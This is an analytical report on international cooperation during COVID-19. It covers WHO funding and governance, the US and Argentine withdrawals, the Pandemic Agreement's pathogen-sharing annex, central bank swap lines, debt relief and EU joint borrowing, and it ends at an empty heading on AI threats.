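Each member's dues depend mainly on the size of its economy, and the WHO can spend them where it sees the greatest need. But most of the WHO's income comes from voluntary gifts by governments and foundations, which usually earmark the money for a particular programme, such as polio eradication. When COVID-19 appeared, dues covered less than a fifth of the budget. The United States, the largest donor, paid about $111 million a year in dues and gave another $570 million voluntarily, according to the *Fact Sheet* from HHS, the American health department.

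The WHO can't use money given for polio to hire people to track a new kind of pneumonia. The Independent Panel recommended that member states' dues, which the WHO can spend more flexibly, cover two-thirds of its base budget. In 2022 governments settled for a goal of half by 2030–31, and they have since raised dues twice, by 20% each time.

### Did the WHO defer to China?

The American government's main charge, made in its announcement of the withdrawal, is that "WHO leadership echoed and praised China's response" while evidence of underreporting was accumulating (quoted in WIBC, *Trump Administration Finalizes U.S. Withdrawal From WHO*, 2026). Tedros did praise China on 30 January 2020, ten days after it admitted that the disease was spreading between people, saying the country was setting a new standard for outbreak response.

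The WHO's defence is that it depended on China's consent. It had no other way to obtain patient data or get a team into Wuhan, and China might have refused both after a public quarrel. Recordings of internal meetings, which the Associated Press obtained in June 2020, support this. In early January, WHO officials were complaining in private that China gave them information only minutes before state television broadcast it, so the WHO's public praise of China was at least partly a tactic.

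The tactic had a serious drawback, because a health minister in Rome or Lagos who heard the praise could not have known about the complaints. The WHO also had other options. During the SARS outbreak in 2003, Gro Harlem Brundtland, then the Director-General, publicly said that China should have been more open, and it did become more open that spring. China also had domestic reasons to do so, since a Chinese doctor had exposed the true number of cases in Beijing. Brundtland was not seeking a second term, whereas Tedros would need governments' votes again in 2022. The Independent Panel proposed a single seven-year term so that a Director-General would not have to court governments he or she might need to criticise, but governments have not adopted the proposal.

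Some of the other American charges are weaker. Jim O'Neill, the deputy health secretary, said that Taiwan had warned the world at the end of 2019 and that the WHO had ignored the warning, according to a report on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票* (林, 2026). But Taiwan's email asked for information, and the WHO put the question to Beijing the next day. The United States also says that the world lost critical weeks because the WHO declared an emergency too late. The Independent Panel thinks the declaration could have come eight days earlier, but most governments then wasted February.

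A second inquiry, by outside experts who reviewed the IHR in 2021, also placed much of the blame on governments. It found the rules broadly sound but poorly implemented. That summer, Tedros asked to audit laboratories in Wuhan, and China refused. His request is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the WHO served Beijing.

### The American exit

President Trump suspended American funding for the WHO in April 2020 and gave formal notice of withdrawal on 6 July, to take effect a year later. Joe Biden cancelled the notice on his first day in office, in January 2021, so the United States did not leave. On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, Trump ordered a new withdrawal. The American government says it took effect on 22 January 2026.

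CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) gives three official reasons for leaving: the WHO had mishandled COVID-19, had failed to reform, and could not show that it was independent of its members' political influence. The administration also objected to "onerous payments" out of proportion to what other members paid. This is a weaker reason to leave than it seems, because the United States could have stopped most of its payments and remained a member.

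Whether the United States has left the WHO is disputed. The WHO's constitution has no exit clause, but when the United States joined in 1948, it reserved the right to withdraw on one year's notice if it met its financial obligations for the current year. It has not paid its dues for 2024 and 2025, which the WHO put at about $260 million in January 2025 (Bloomberg's *US Walks Away From WHO Leaving Unpaid Tab of About $260 Million*). A State Department official denied that American law required the country to pay before leaving, according to Prothom Alo's *US withdraws from the World Health Organization* (2026).

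In May 2026 a committee of the Assembly agreed to suspend the United States' vote from May 2027 if its debt, then put at $280 million, remained unpaid. Suspending the vote makes sense only if the United States is still a member. Gian Luca Burci, a former legal counsel of the WHO, told Health Policy Watch that the WHO considers the country a member until it pays. Its legal status makes little practical difference for now, because the United States has stopped all funding, recalled its staff and left the WHO's committees.

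The United States had given the WHO nearly $1.3 billion in 2022 and 2023. For 2026–27, the WHO cut its base budget by 21%, from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. Other donors had also reduced their contributions, so the United States was not solely responsible for the cut. The WHO reduced its headquarters from 76 departments to 34. It employed 9,401 people at the start of 2025, and 2,371 of them were dismissed or chose to leave within about half a year, according to internal documents that Reuters saw and 林 cites.

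China promised in May 2025 to give the WHO an extra $500 million over five years. Seventeen months later, 林 reported that there was no record of any specific payment. The report comes from Taiwanese media, which have their own quarrel with Beijing, and a missing record does not prove that no money arrived. Even if China pays in full, $100 million a year would replace only about a seventh of what the United States used to provide.

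The United States also gave up the outbreak data that other countries share through the WHO. The Independent's *US completes withdrawal from World Health Organization* reported that US officials have acknowledged they have not settled how to replace it. The State Department has begun work on direct health arrangements with roughly 60 countries. These may serve American interests well, but the next outbreak may start in a country without one, and China seems an unlikely partner.

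Argentina followed the American example in March 2025, when President Javier Milei's government notified the United Nations that it would leave the WHO after a year, citing differences over the handling of the pandemic. Argentina had not reserved a right to withdraw when it joined. The WHO's executive board nonetheless adopted a draft, proposed by Argentina and Israel, that asked the Assembly to endorse the exit (Ahram Online's *WHO assembly to decide on US withdrawal in May*). According to Think Global Health's *Argentina, the WHO, and an Exit Door That Doesn't Exist* (2026), the board did so against its own legal advice.

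On 22 May 2026 the World Health Assembly took note of Argentina's letter and resolved that no further action was desirable "at this stage". Petrie-Flom Center's *Making Argentina Less Safe* (2026) treats this as formal acknowledgement of the withdrawal. *World Health Assembly Declines to Recognize Argentina's Withdrawal From WHO* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reads it the opposite way, which is more convincing because Paraguay had proposed explicit recognition and the compromise left it out. The WHO did something similar when seven Soviet-bloc states tried to leave in 1949 and 1950. It listed them as inactive, and they later returned without reapplying. This approach makes it easy for a future Argentine government to come back, but it also means that leaving has fewer consequences.

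### The amended health regulations

The remaining members kept changing the rules. Amendments to the IHR that the Assembly had adopted in June 2024 came into force on 19 September 2025. They created a second, higher alert called a "pandemic emergency", for an outbreak that is spreading widely or likely to do so, and that threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies. Each country must also name an authority responsible for carrying out the rules, and a new committee of member states helps countries carry them out. Other changes are meant to improve poor countries' access to money and medical products.

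An amendment to the IHR binds every state that does not reject it in time. The United States rejected these amendments in July 2025, saying they threatened its sovereignty, and Italy and Israel were among the few others that rejected them. Canada accepted them late, and they took effect there on 19 May 2026, according to *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), a report by Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to the WHO's plans. The sovereignty objection is hard to reconcile with the text, which gives the WHO no power to order a lockdown or close a border.

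The amendments would have changed little in January 2020. The 24-hour deadline for notifying the WHO still starts only when a government finishes its assessment, and the WHO still has no right to enter a country without permission. The new committee may assist governments but not punish them, and a country that reports honestly can still expect travel bans. The experts who reviewed the IHR in 2021 had asked for a lower level of alert that the WHO could issue before an outbreak qualified as an international emergency. Governments instead added a level above that, which would not have helped then because the emergency committee could not at first agree that the outbreak met even the existing standard.

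Two outbreaks in 2026 put the amended system to use. One was a hantavirus scare on a cruise ship, which renewed the argument about international cooperation, Geneva Solutions reported in May. The other was an outbreak of Ebola caused by the Bundibugyo virus, which the WHO declared a PHEIC but not a pandemic emergency. The WHO could evidently still declare an emergency without American money or staff. This is limited evidence, because neither outbreak set off a worldwide scramble for vaccine like the one that divided governments in 2021. The established Ebola vaccine targets a different species of the virus, so researchers needed Bundibugyo samples and sequences to develop a new one. Governments were still negotiating the terms for sharing such material at the time.

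### What the Pandemic Agreement promises

The Pandemic Agreement took three years to negotiate. On 19 May 2025 a committee of the Assembly approved it by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, including Russia, Iran, Italy and Israel. The full Assembly adopted it the next day, and the United States took no part in either decision.

Parties to the WHO Pandemic Agreement must draw up plans to prevent outbreaks, including those that start in animals, and must work towards spreading vaccine production across more regions. Many of their other duties are weak. Companies are to transfer technology on "mutually agreed" terms, so they can decline. The agreement's wording on export restrictions repeats the G20's promise of March 2020, which was loose enough that most of the governments that blocked mask exports that spring could have claimed to be keeping it.

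The firmest promise concerns vaccines, drugs and tests. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would give the WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of its output as it is produced, at least half as a donation and the rest at affordable prices. Manufacturers had delivered 7.8 billion doses of COVID-19 vaccine by late October 2021. A fifth of that is 1.56 billion, about three times what COVAX had delivered by mid-November. Under this arrangement, the WHO would also have received its share from the first week instead of waiting behind earlier customers.

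That calculation assumes that every manufacturer takes part, but the treaty leaves the definition of a participating manufacturer to an unfinished annex. It also assumes that governments let manufacturers export the doses. India's export halt would have stopped the Serum Institute's share just as it stopped COVAX's order.

Under Article 22, the treaty does not let the WHO impose lockdowns or compulsory vaccination, as even Rebel News points out. Critics often claim that it would.

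At least 60 countries must ratify the agreement before it takes effect. No country can sign it yet, because it opens for signature only after the Assembly adopts the annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (the PABS annex). The Governing Pandemics Snapshot (2026) calls this arrangement uncommon in international law.

### Samples in exchange for vaccines

Countries where new diseases appear would promise to share samples and genetic sequences quickly. In return, they would get part of whatever companies made from this material. The Geneva Graduate Institute's *Pandemic Agreement's Unfinished Chapter* calls this a search for a "global grand bargain" and notes that scientists used to share such material fairly openly. The vaccine shortage of 2021 persuaded many governments to ask for something in exchange.

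The WHO already has a working precedent for linking virus sharing to vaccine access. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending it samples of H5N1 bird flu because foreign companies were using them to make vaccines that Indonesia could not afford. After four years of talks, governments agreed on a framework under which influenza laboratories share viruses, while manufacturers sign contracts with the WHO, pay towards preparedness and promise to supply part of their output in a pandemic. The framework covers only influenza and was developed around physical samples.

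A virus's genetic sequence is much harder to control than a physical sample. Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists released the genome in January 2020, without needing a sample from Wuhan. Supporters of open access see this as the best argument for leaving access to sequences unrestricted. Countries that supply the sequences see it as evidence that a company can take all it needs from a database and owe nothing to anyone.

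About 100 low- and middle-income countries therefore want compulsory benefit-sharing in return for their data, according to Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement on Hold* (2026). China and India belong to the Group for Equity, which presses the poorer countries' case, but they are also huge vaccine producers, so the two sides don't divide neatly into states that hold samples and states that make vaccines.

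The sides disagree most about contracts. In December 2025 more than 80 states submitted draft standard contracts that would tie access to enforceable duties from the start (Buder, 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). The European Union and other industrialised countries replied that imposing full duties on every user from the earliest research would slow scientists down, burden small companies and push people to bypass the system. That objection is reasonable for a university laboratory that downloads a hundred sequences and never sells anything, but it is a weaker argument for exempting a large vaccine company.

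Developed countries have also argued for anonymous access to sequences. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* says that anonymity would make it impossible to run benefit-sharing effectively. Without knowing who downloaded a sequence, nobody can show that a company used it.

*Pandemic Talks Consider Two Opposing Models for Pathogen Sharing* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that the African countries and the EU each put forward a model in July 2026. Under the African countries' "federated" model, samples and data would stay with the country or region that supplied them. A manufacturer that wanted them would have to accept the supplier's access terms and sign a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO. The EU's "hybrid" model would connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules and let each supplier choose among three kinds of access.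 *PABS hybrid landing zone* (2026), a set of slides on the EU's model, states that no country would have to share openly. Both models would attach a permanent identifier to each sample and the sequences made from it, so that others could trace their origin.

### How much is a sample worth?

All of this assumes that holding samples gives a country power over manufacturers. James Love of Knowledge Ecology International, which campaigns for wider access to medicines, doubts this. In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (2026), he argues that the same pathogen is usually available from several sources, so a company that dislikes the terms can get it elsewhere.

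Some invented numbers show when he would be right. Suppose a vaccine would earn its maker $10 billion and the duties in the contract would cost it $1.5 billion. If the company refuses to sign, it has a probability p of getting the sequence some other way. Signing pays, in billions of dollars, if

10 − 1.5 > 10p,

so the company signs only if p is below 85%. While an outbreak is confined to one country, p may be low. By the end of January 2020, when more than a dozen countries had patients of their own, it was close to 100%. The American health arrangements with individual countries might raise it further, if they bring samples to American companies outside the WHO's system.

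Pakistan's delegate gave negotiators a partial answer in November, saying that "availability somewhere" is not the same as timely and lawful access, as Cullinan (2026) reports in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*. A company that obtains the sequence three weeks after its rivals may earn far less than $10 billion, so quick access is worth paying for even if slower access is free. The supplying country would then have bargaining power only briefly, and would have the most in the days when the world most needs it to share without bargaining.

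Love would impose the duties when a company applies to sell its product, since governments clearly control that step and nobody would have to prove which sequence the company had used. The biggest markets, though, belong to rich countries. If Malawi refuses to authorise a vaccine, it mostly harms Malawians. The EU could make authorisation conditional on sharing with Malawi, but it would be restraining its own companies for the benefit of others, which rich governments declined to do in 2021.

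The negotiators have also reopened the question of when a government must report a dangerous pathogen. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that many countries, particularly developed ones, want states to notify the WHO within 24 hours of identifying one. Others want a national risk assessment first, because scientists may find a new virus in remote wildlife that threatens nobody at the time. That is a reasonable concern for wildlife discoveries, but requiring an assessment first when patients are already in hospital would reproduce the loophole in the IHR that let China delay notifying the WHO. Ramakrishnan writes for the Third World Network, which sympathises with developing countries, but he quotes one of their delegates saying that they will accept no duty to share while rich countries refuse contracts and early benefits.

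### The deadline moves

Negotiators were supposed to finish the annex by May 2026. They ran out of time in March, met again in late April, and asked for an extension on 1 May. The Assembly gave them until May 2027 and instructed them to develop legally binding contracts, which made a purely voluntary scheme less likely. A special session could have adopted the annex in late 2026, but Buder found that few people close to the negotiations expected it.

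The EU has accepted to a limited degree that companies should share products during a PHEIC as well as in a pandemic, according to Health Policy Watch's *Despite Delays, Negotiations Over Critical PABS Annex to WHO Pandemic Treaty*. In September the negotiators came closer to agreeing that both a list of pathogens and a risk assessment should determine what the system covers.

The ninth meeting ended on 13 November 2026 without a final text. Tovar da Silva Nunes, the Brazilian co-chair, reported significant progress on both access and benefits, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). He had also reported meaningful progress in July, so his remarks are a poor guide to how close an agreement is. At the start of the meeting, the African countries still insisted that access and benefit-sharing were inseparable, and Indonesia said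 that no country wanted to depend on charity in the next pandemic.

Three more rounds of talks are due in January, February and March 2027. If the Assembly adopts the annex that May, governments can begin to sign and ratify the agreement. The WHO's tobacco treaty, which needed only 40 ratifications, came into force 21 months after its adoption. At the same pace, the Pandemic Agreement would come into force in early 2029, nine years after the WHO declared the COVID-19 emergency.

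## Where did states cooperate, and what explains the difference?

States cooperated most readily when helping required little sacrifice. Central banks supplied one another with hundreds of billions of dollars within weeks, lenders let poor countries postpone debt payments, and scientists published virus genomes for anyone to use. The European Union's joint borrowing was an exception because some members accepted a real financial cost to help others. Several of these successes were smaller than they looked or left out the countries that most needed help.

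### Genomes, preprints and trials

After the first coronavirus genome became public in January 2020, laboratories around the world shared the genomes they sequenced, mostly through GISAID, a database launched in 2008 for influenza sequences. It held a million of them by April 2021. GISAID's users must identify themselves and credit the laboratories that supplied the data, which gave scientists in poorer countries some assurance that others would not take their work without acknowledgement. But Britain and the United States supplied a large share of the genomes, while many poor countries could sequence very few, so a new variant could spread in those countries for some time before anyone noticed it.

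Scientists also published faster than usual. In late January 2020 many journals and research funders promised to make findings about the outbreak free to read, and encouraged researchers to release preprints, which are papers that other experts have not yet reviewed. Scientists posted more than 30,000 preprints about COVID-19 within about ten months. Some were badly wrong. One, posted on 31 January, suggested that the virus contained suspicious pieces of HIV, and was withdrawn within days after other scientists criticised the analysis.

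Scientists did most of this cooperating, and governments mainly had to leave them alone. China's government did not always do so. In the spring of 2020, Chinese universities told their researchers that papers on the virus's origin needed official approval, which made it harder to share findings that might embarrass the state.

Testing drugs took more organisation. In March 2020 the WHO launched the Solidarity trial, in which hospitals randomly assigned patients to one of several existing drugs or to ordinary care. A country with a small outbreak could not have recruited enough patients alone. By October, the researchers had results for 11,330 patients in 405 hospitals in 30 countries, and none of the four treatments tested clearly reduced deaths. This was useful because doctors had been giving many patients hydroxychloroquine, one of the four.

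Neither the United States nor China was among the 30 countries. Britain ran its own trial, RECOVERY, which found in June 2020 that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths by about a third among patients on ventilators. Hospitals everywhere could use that finding as soon as they heard of it. The most valuable early treatment discovery therefore came from a national trial. Britain had enough patients to run it and enough to gain from the answer, and publishing the result left British patients no worse off.

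Welsh grades such successes on a scale. Governments may merely copy one another, as Western countries did when they studied South Korea's response, or they may coordinate by agreeing on a common rule. Full cooperation also requires repeated dealings and reciprocal commitments to a shared goal. By her measure, governments mostly competed with or copied one another in the early months. They coordinated later, for example in research on treatments, but real political cooperation remained rare.

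### Dollars for foreign central banks

The fastest and largest act of cooperation was in finance. Companies and banks worldwide borrow and trade in dollars, and in March 2020 they suddenly wanted many more. Wells (2024) explains in *The Fed's Dollar Liquidity Swap Lines* that dollar holders would not part with such a safe asset. A foreign bank that could not get dollars might have had to stop lending or sell assets at a loss.

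The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, responded with swap lines, which are agreements to exchange dollars for another currency for a short time. If banks in Tokyo need dollars, for example, the Bank of Japan lends them dollars through an auction and takes collateral. It gets the dollars from the Federal Reserve in exchange for yen of the same value. After a week, or in some cases 84 days, the two central banks reverse the exchange at the original rate, and the Bank of Japan pays a fee. If a bank in Tokyo fails in the meantime, the Bank of Japan takes the loss, so the Federal Reserve runs little risk.

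The Federal Reserve already had permanent swap lines with the central banks of the euro area, Japan, Britain, Switzerland and Canada. On 15 March 2020 the six central banks cut the rate for borrowing dollars through these lines from 0.5 to 0.25 percentage points above a market interest rate (Choi, Goldberg and colleagues 2022). Four days later the Federal Reserve opened temporary lines with nine more central banks. Those of Australia, Brazil, Mexico, Singapore, South Korea and Sweden could each draw up to $60 billion, and those of Denmark, Norway and New Zealand up to $30 billion each, according to the Congressional Research Service. From 20 March the central banks with permanent lines offered one-week dollar loans daily instead of weekly.

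Drawings on the Federal Reserve's dollar swap lines peaked at $449 billion in late May 2020. Japan and the euro area accounted for about 82% of that, and the nine temporary partners together always had less than $50 billion outstanding. Brazil, Sweden, New Zealand and Canada drew nothing, though having access to the lines may have calmed their markets.

The Federal Reserve offered swap lines to only a few partners, all of which had also had them during the financial crisis of 2007–09, though some never drew on them. China, India, South Africa and all low-income countries were left out. The Federal Reserve created a second facility that let foreign monetary authorities with accounts there temporarily exchange American government bonds for dollars. This was open to more countries, but they could use it only if they already owned such bonds. Choi and colleagues found that few had used it by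 mid-2022.

The United States had strong reasons of its own to help. Foreign governments and central banks were selling American government bonds to raise dollars, and their holdings at the Federal Reserve fell by nearly $150 billion in March and another $70 billion in April. The sales were straining the market where the American government borrows. The New York Fed's *Central Bank Swap Arrangements* describes the purpose of the swap lines as protecting the supply of credit to households and businesses "both domestically and abroad".

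It is harder to say how much the swap lines achieved. Choi and colleagues conclude that the swaps helped stabilise markets, but all four researchers work for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which operates the lines. The Federal Reserve was also buying enormous quantities of bonds in the same weeks, which would have calmed markets anyway.

Daniel Drezner, a political scientist, calls the swap lines the "one area of unparalleled American leadership" during the crisis. His paper *The Song Remains the Same* (2020) cites the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, which concluded that the Federal Reserve had acted as the world's lender of last resort. Two weeks after the Federal Reserve added the nine partners, the Trump administration asked 3M to stop sending masks to Canada and Latin America. The Federal Reserve could create more dollars, so lending them abroad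 did not leave Americans short, whereas each mask sent abroad left one fewer for American hospitals. The Federal Reserve also did not need the president's permission to lend.

### Relief for indebted governments

On 15 April 2020 the G20 offered to let 73 of the world's poorer countries postpone payments on loans from other governments. The scheme ran from May 2020 to the end of 2021, and 48 countries used it to postpone a total of about $12.9 billion. This was roughly 3% of what central banks had drawn from the Federal Reserve at the peak, although it mattered more to countries like Zambia and Ethiopia than the same sum would have to Japan.

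China took part alongside the United States, Europe and Japan, and it was the largest government lender to these countries. Its participation is good evidence that rivals could act together. But lenders lost little over time, because borrowers still had to repay with interest. China also classed the state-owned China Development Bank as a commercial lender, so the scheme did not bind the bank. The G20 asked private lenders to offer similar terms, but almost none did. Some governments did not apply because they feared investors would see applying as a sign of trouble. Most middle-income countries did not qualify, even if they had heavy debts.

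The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial difficulty, took a much larger step in August 2021, when it created reserves worth $650 billion and distributed them among its members. Governments can exchange these reserves, called special drawing rights, with other members for dollars, euros or other major currencies. Each country's share depended on its IMF quota, which roughly follows the size of its economy, so low-income countries got about $21 billion, or 3% of the total. Rich countries, which had little need of extra reserves, got more than half.

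In the spring of 2020, the United States opposed other governments' proposal for a large allocation of IMF reserves. Its main objection, made by Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin, was that about 70% would go to G20 countries, most of which did not need it. This was a fair criticism of the formula for dividing the reserves but a weaker reason to refuse, since creating them cost the United States almost nothing and poor countries would have received their share at once. The United States has enough votes to block an allocation, so the other members had to wait until the Biden administration agreed. The IMF issued the reserves in August 2021, after a delay of about 16 months. Rich governments later promised to pass on $100 billion of their reserves to countries in greater need. Afghanistan received no usable share because the IMF suspended its access when the Taliban took Kabul that month.

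### Europe's change of course

In March 2020 France and Germany blocked mask exports to their neighbours. By June the EU's members had agreed to let the European Commission buy vaccines for all of them, and on 21 July they agreed to borrow €750 billion (in 2018 prices) together, far more than they had ever borrowed jointly before. The Commission would pass on €390 billion as grants and €360 billion as loans, with more going to poorer and harder-hit members. Italy was among the biggest recipients.

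The grants cost some members money, because the EU will repay the debt until 2058 from a budget to which Germany and the Netherlands contribute more than they receive. Germany had long opposed joint debt, but in May 2020 Chancellor Angela Merkel and President Macron proposed €500 billion in grants. The Netherlands, Austria, Sweden and Denmark objected. They got the grants reduced and won larger rebates on their budget payments.

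EU governments acted out of self-interest as well as generosity. German companies sell much of what they make to the rest of the EU, and a collapse in Italy or Spain could have threatened the euro. But each government could have hoped that the others would pay for the rescue, which is the usual reason such rescues fail. This one succeeded because the members already had a common budget, an executive to run the scheme and decades of practice in trading concessions.

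The EU's recovery fund was also slow. Hungary and Poland blocked the package in November 2020 because it tied EU money to respect for the rule of law, and they relented in December. The Commission did not sell the first bonds until June 2021, 15 months after the worst weeks in northern Italy. Countries outside the EU got no share of the fund, and Britain, which had left in January 2020, chose not to join the EU's joint vaccine purchases.

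### Fourteen episodes compared

Scholars and politicians have blamed the failures mainly on great-power rivalry, weak institutions, populist leaders, a lack of American leadership, or the ordinary pursuit of national interest. The table compares the main episodes of the pandemic by four features that might explain why states cooperated in some and not in others. "Excludable" means the owner could keep the benefit for itself. An institution is "weak" if it existed but had wide exceptions or little power.

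| Episode | Excludable? | Parties | Existing institution | Cost to the giver | Result | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's first warnings | No, once published | All states | Weak | High | Late | Interest, weak institutions |
| South Africa's Omicron report | No, once published | All states | Weak | High | Prompt | None of the five |
| Masks within the EU, March 2020 | Yes | Allies | Yes | High | Withheld, then released | Interest |
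| American masks for neighbours | Yes | Mostly allies | Weak | High | Restricted, then eased | Interest |
| Vaccines in 2021 | Yes | All states | New | High at first | Rich countries first | Interest |
| Records on the virus's origin | Yes | Rivals | Weak | High | Withheld | Interest, rivalry |
| UN ceasefire resolution | No | Rivals | Yes | Almost none | Delayed 100 days | Rivalry |
| Restraint towards rivals' vaccines | Does not apply | Rivals | No | Low | Failed | Rivalry |
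| Virus genomes after January 2020 | No, once published | All states | Yes | Low | Widely shared | Interest |
| Solidarity trial | No, once published | Mixed | New | Low | 30 countries joined | Interest |
| Dollar swap lines | Yes | Mostly allies | Yes | Almost none | Opened within days | Interest, US leadership |
| G20 debt suspension | Yes | Rivals and allies | Yes | Low | Agreed, but small | Interest |
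| IMF reserves | Yes | IMF members | Yes | Almost none | Agreed after 16 months | US leadership |
| EU joint borrowing | Yes | Allies | Yes | High for some | Agreed | Institutions |

Governments were more likely to cooperate when helping required little sacrifice. They cooperated in five of the seven episodes where this was the case, and the two exceptions, the ceasefire resolution and the attacks on vaccines, both involved rivals. In the seven episodes that required a large sacrifice, governments at first failed to cooperate in all but two, South Africa's report and the EU's borrowing.

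Masks and vaccines were hard to share because every one sent abroad left fewer at home. That governments could withhold them mattered less, since governments could also have withheld dollars, debt relief and IMF reserves, yet they shared these. Cooperation succeeded in four of the eight episodes in which governments could withhold the benefit.

The presence or absence of a working institution correctly predicts whether states cooperated for 10 of the 14 episodes, if weak and new institutions count as absent. That is as many as cost predicts, but the number falls to eight if weak institutions count as working. The result therefore depends heavily on how one classifies a body like the WHO, which was active but could not make China share its records.

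Some of the results are debatable too. The IMF allocation came late, but it counts as a success because the money was still useful when it arrived. The Security Council eventually adopted the ceasefire resolution, which counts as a failure because hardly any armed group acted on it. A reader who cared mainly about speed would call both failures.

### Rivalry and populism

Drezner argues that states cooperated little in 2020 partly because the world was already moving towards two dominant powers, China and the United States, and towards less open economies. The ceasefire dispute and the Pentagon's campaign against Sinovac support his argument. Neither government would have lost anything it needed by behaving better, so their conduct is hard to explain without rivalry.

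But allies also withheld supplies from one another. In March 2020 France seized masks that Italy and Spain had ordered, and in April the United States restricted exports to Canada. Rivalry cannot have caused that. Rivals also sometimes cooperated, as when China joined the debt suspension. Drezner himself notes that in the early months Trump put his trade deal with China ahead of demanding information about the virus.

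Welsh points out that earlier rivals cooperated better. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union signed nuclear arms treaties once each could check what the other was doing. In 1990 they also agreed to destroy chemical weapons, which gave momentum to a worldwide ban two years later. She doubts that a pandemic would lead to similar inspection agreements, because governments disagree about how much it threatens them and because the present rivalry has spread into health policy.

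Drezner published his paper in August 2020, before any vaccine had completed its trials. He thought the pandemic would do little to change world politics, and he was relieved that forecasts of millions of deaths had not come true, though they soon did. His account of why governments failed to cooperate that spring could still be right despite that mistake, but he wrote too early to test it against the much harder choices of 2021.

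Populism explains less than rivalry does. Tana Johnson, another political scientist, observes in *Ordinary Patterns in an Extraordinary Crisis* (2020) that leaders in New Zealand and South Korea readily followed their health advisers, while those in Brazil and Russia resisted. Jon Pevehouse, whom Welsh quotes, adds that foreign criticism may not shame a populist leader, who can treat it as a "badge of honour". This helps to explain Trump's attack on the WHO, but not the hoarding. Merkel, Macron and Biden were not populists, yet Merkel's and Macron's governments kept masks at home, and Biden's sent little vaccine abroad until most Americans who wanted a dose could get one.

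### Institutions and leadership

The institutional weakness that mattered in January 2020 was partly a choice governments had made when there was no emergency. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, WHO staff drafted new health regulations that would have made permanent the tools they had just used against that disease. According to Johnson, Brazil, Canada, China, India, Russia and others made sure that the regulations gave the WHO no real power over governments that broke them.

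Johnson describes a dilemma behind such choices. Member states want an organisation to answer to them, but they also need it to be insulated, so that no single government can easily steer or punish it. With little insulation, its strongest members use it as a weapon in their quarrels, as happened to the WHO when the United States cut its funding. Governments complain that nobody controls a highly insulated organisation, and they look for ways around it. The Federal Reserve shows what insulation can achieve, but it is a national body with a duty to Americans, and it helped foreigners when that also served the American economy.

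Strong institutions did not guarantee cooperation. The Security Council's binding powers were of no use while two of its permanent members were quarrelling. The EU had a court, a single market and an executive that could start legal proceedings, yet its members still blocked exports to one another for some weeks. Its institutions did keep those bans short and make the later deal on borrowing possible. Punishment is not an especially promising remedy. Welsh reports that only a small minority of international agreements provide for it, and that governments have avoided suing over outbreaks because the next one might start on their own territory.

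Johnson emphasises leadership. She argues that governments are ordinarily inclined to blame international bodies, favour their short-term interests and distrust experts, and that cooperation depends on "resolute leadership" to overcome these habits. In past crises, the United States often took on extra burdens to provide it. She admits that scholars have not adequately explained why such leadership fades, so her account describes its absence more fully than it explains it.

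The change of American president in January 2021 allows a rough test of how much American leadership mattered, since the pandemic continued. Within weeks the United States had cancelled its first withdrawal from the WHO, joined COVAX and dropped its objection to a large IMF allocation. These steps required fairly little sacrifice. The United States changed its policy on scarce vaccine much more slowly, and made its large offer of doses to COVAX only in June. American leadership therefore seems to have made the most difference where the United States could block a decision and had little to lose by allowing it.

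### When does sharing pay?

Self-interest fits more of the episodes than any other explanation, but it must also account for why governments sometimes share. Johnson uses the Prisoners' Dilemma, a standard model of a collective action problem between two parties. Neither party shares if they meet only once, but if they expect to meet again, each may share to keep the other sharing.

Suppose that a country gains H in a round when it hoards and the other shares, S when both share, and N when neither does. After one act of hoarding, neither ever shares again. If d is the chance of another round after each one, sharing gives a country S / (1 − d) in total, while hoarding gives it H now and dN / (1 − d) later. Sharing is at least as good when

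d ≥ (H − S) / (H − N).

With H = 5, S = 3 and N = 1, the chance of dealing again must be at least 50% for cooperation to hold. A severe shortage makes hoarding more tempting. If it raises H to 9, the chance must be at least 75%. A central bank can create its own currency at will, so for dollars H may hardly exceed S. If H is 3.2, a chance of about 9% is enough.

This helps explain why states were more likely to cooperate when sharing required them to give up less and when they belonged to a lasting institution. The amount a state gives up by sharing determines how large H is compared with S, while a lasting institution raises d because its members know they will meet again. The Federal Reserve had been lending dollars to other central banks in this way, on and off, since 2007. EU governments had to deal with one another every week, which gave France a reason to release some of the masks it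 had seized. A health ministry that needed vaccine from a country it seldom dealt with had much less to offer in return later.

The model assumes that the countries need each other equally, but in 2021 many did not. Welsh regards this unequal dependence as the main obstacle and suggests compensating countries that lose by cooperating. Under the ozone agreements, for example, the United States and other industrial countries created a fund to reimburse developing countries for the full cost of complying. A similar fund could compensate a country like South Africa for the tourism it lost after reporting a variant. It would work less well for scarce vaccines, because money cannot quickly replace doses a government has given away.

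Explaining states' choices by their interests can also become impossible to disprove. If a refusal to help counts as proof that helping would have harmed the government's interests, or if damaging a rival's reputation counts as an interest, no government could ever have acted against its interests. The explanation is useful only when someone can separately measure what a government would give up by helping, as with masks, doses or euros. Under that limit, interest does not explain the campaign against Sinovac, which gave Americans no protection. It also does not easily explain why South Africa reported Omicron, since the country had good reason to expect the travel bans that followed.

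Fourteen episodes give little basis for choosing among five explanations. Even four features with two values each would produce 16 combinations, more than the table could cover. The episodes also come from a single pandemic and involve many of the same governments, and one decision often influenced the next. For example, COVAX's deliveries were late partly because of contracts that rich countries had already signed.

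The way the table uses the label "rivals" also probably makes rivalry look more damaging than it was. The label mostly marks cases that turned into quarrels between the United States and China. Cases in which the two countries quietly went along with the same decision, such as the debt suspension and the IMF allocation, appear as dealings among larger groups.

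## How much does COVID-19 tell us about an AI threat?

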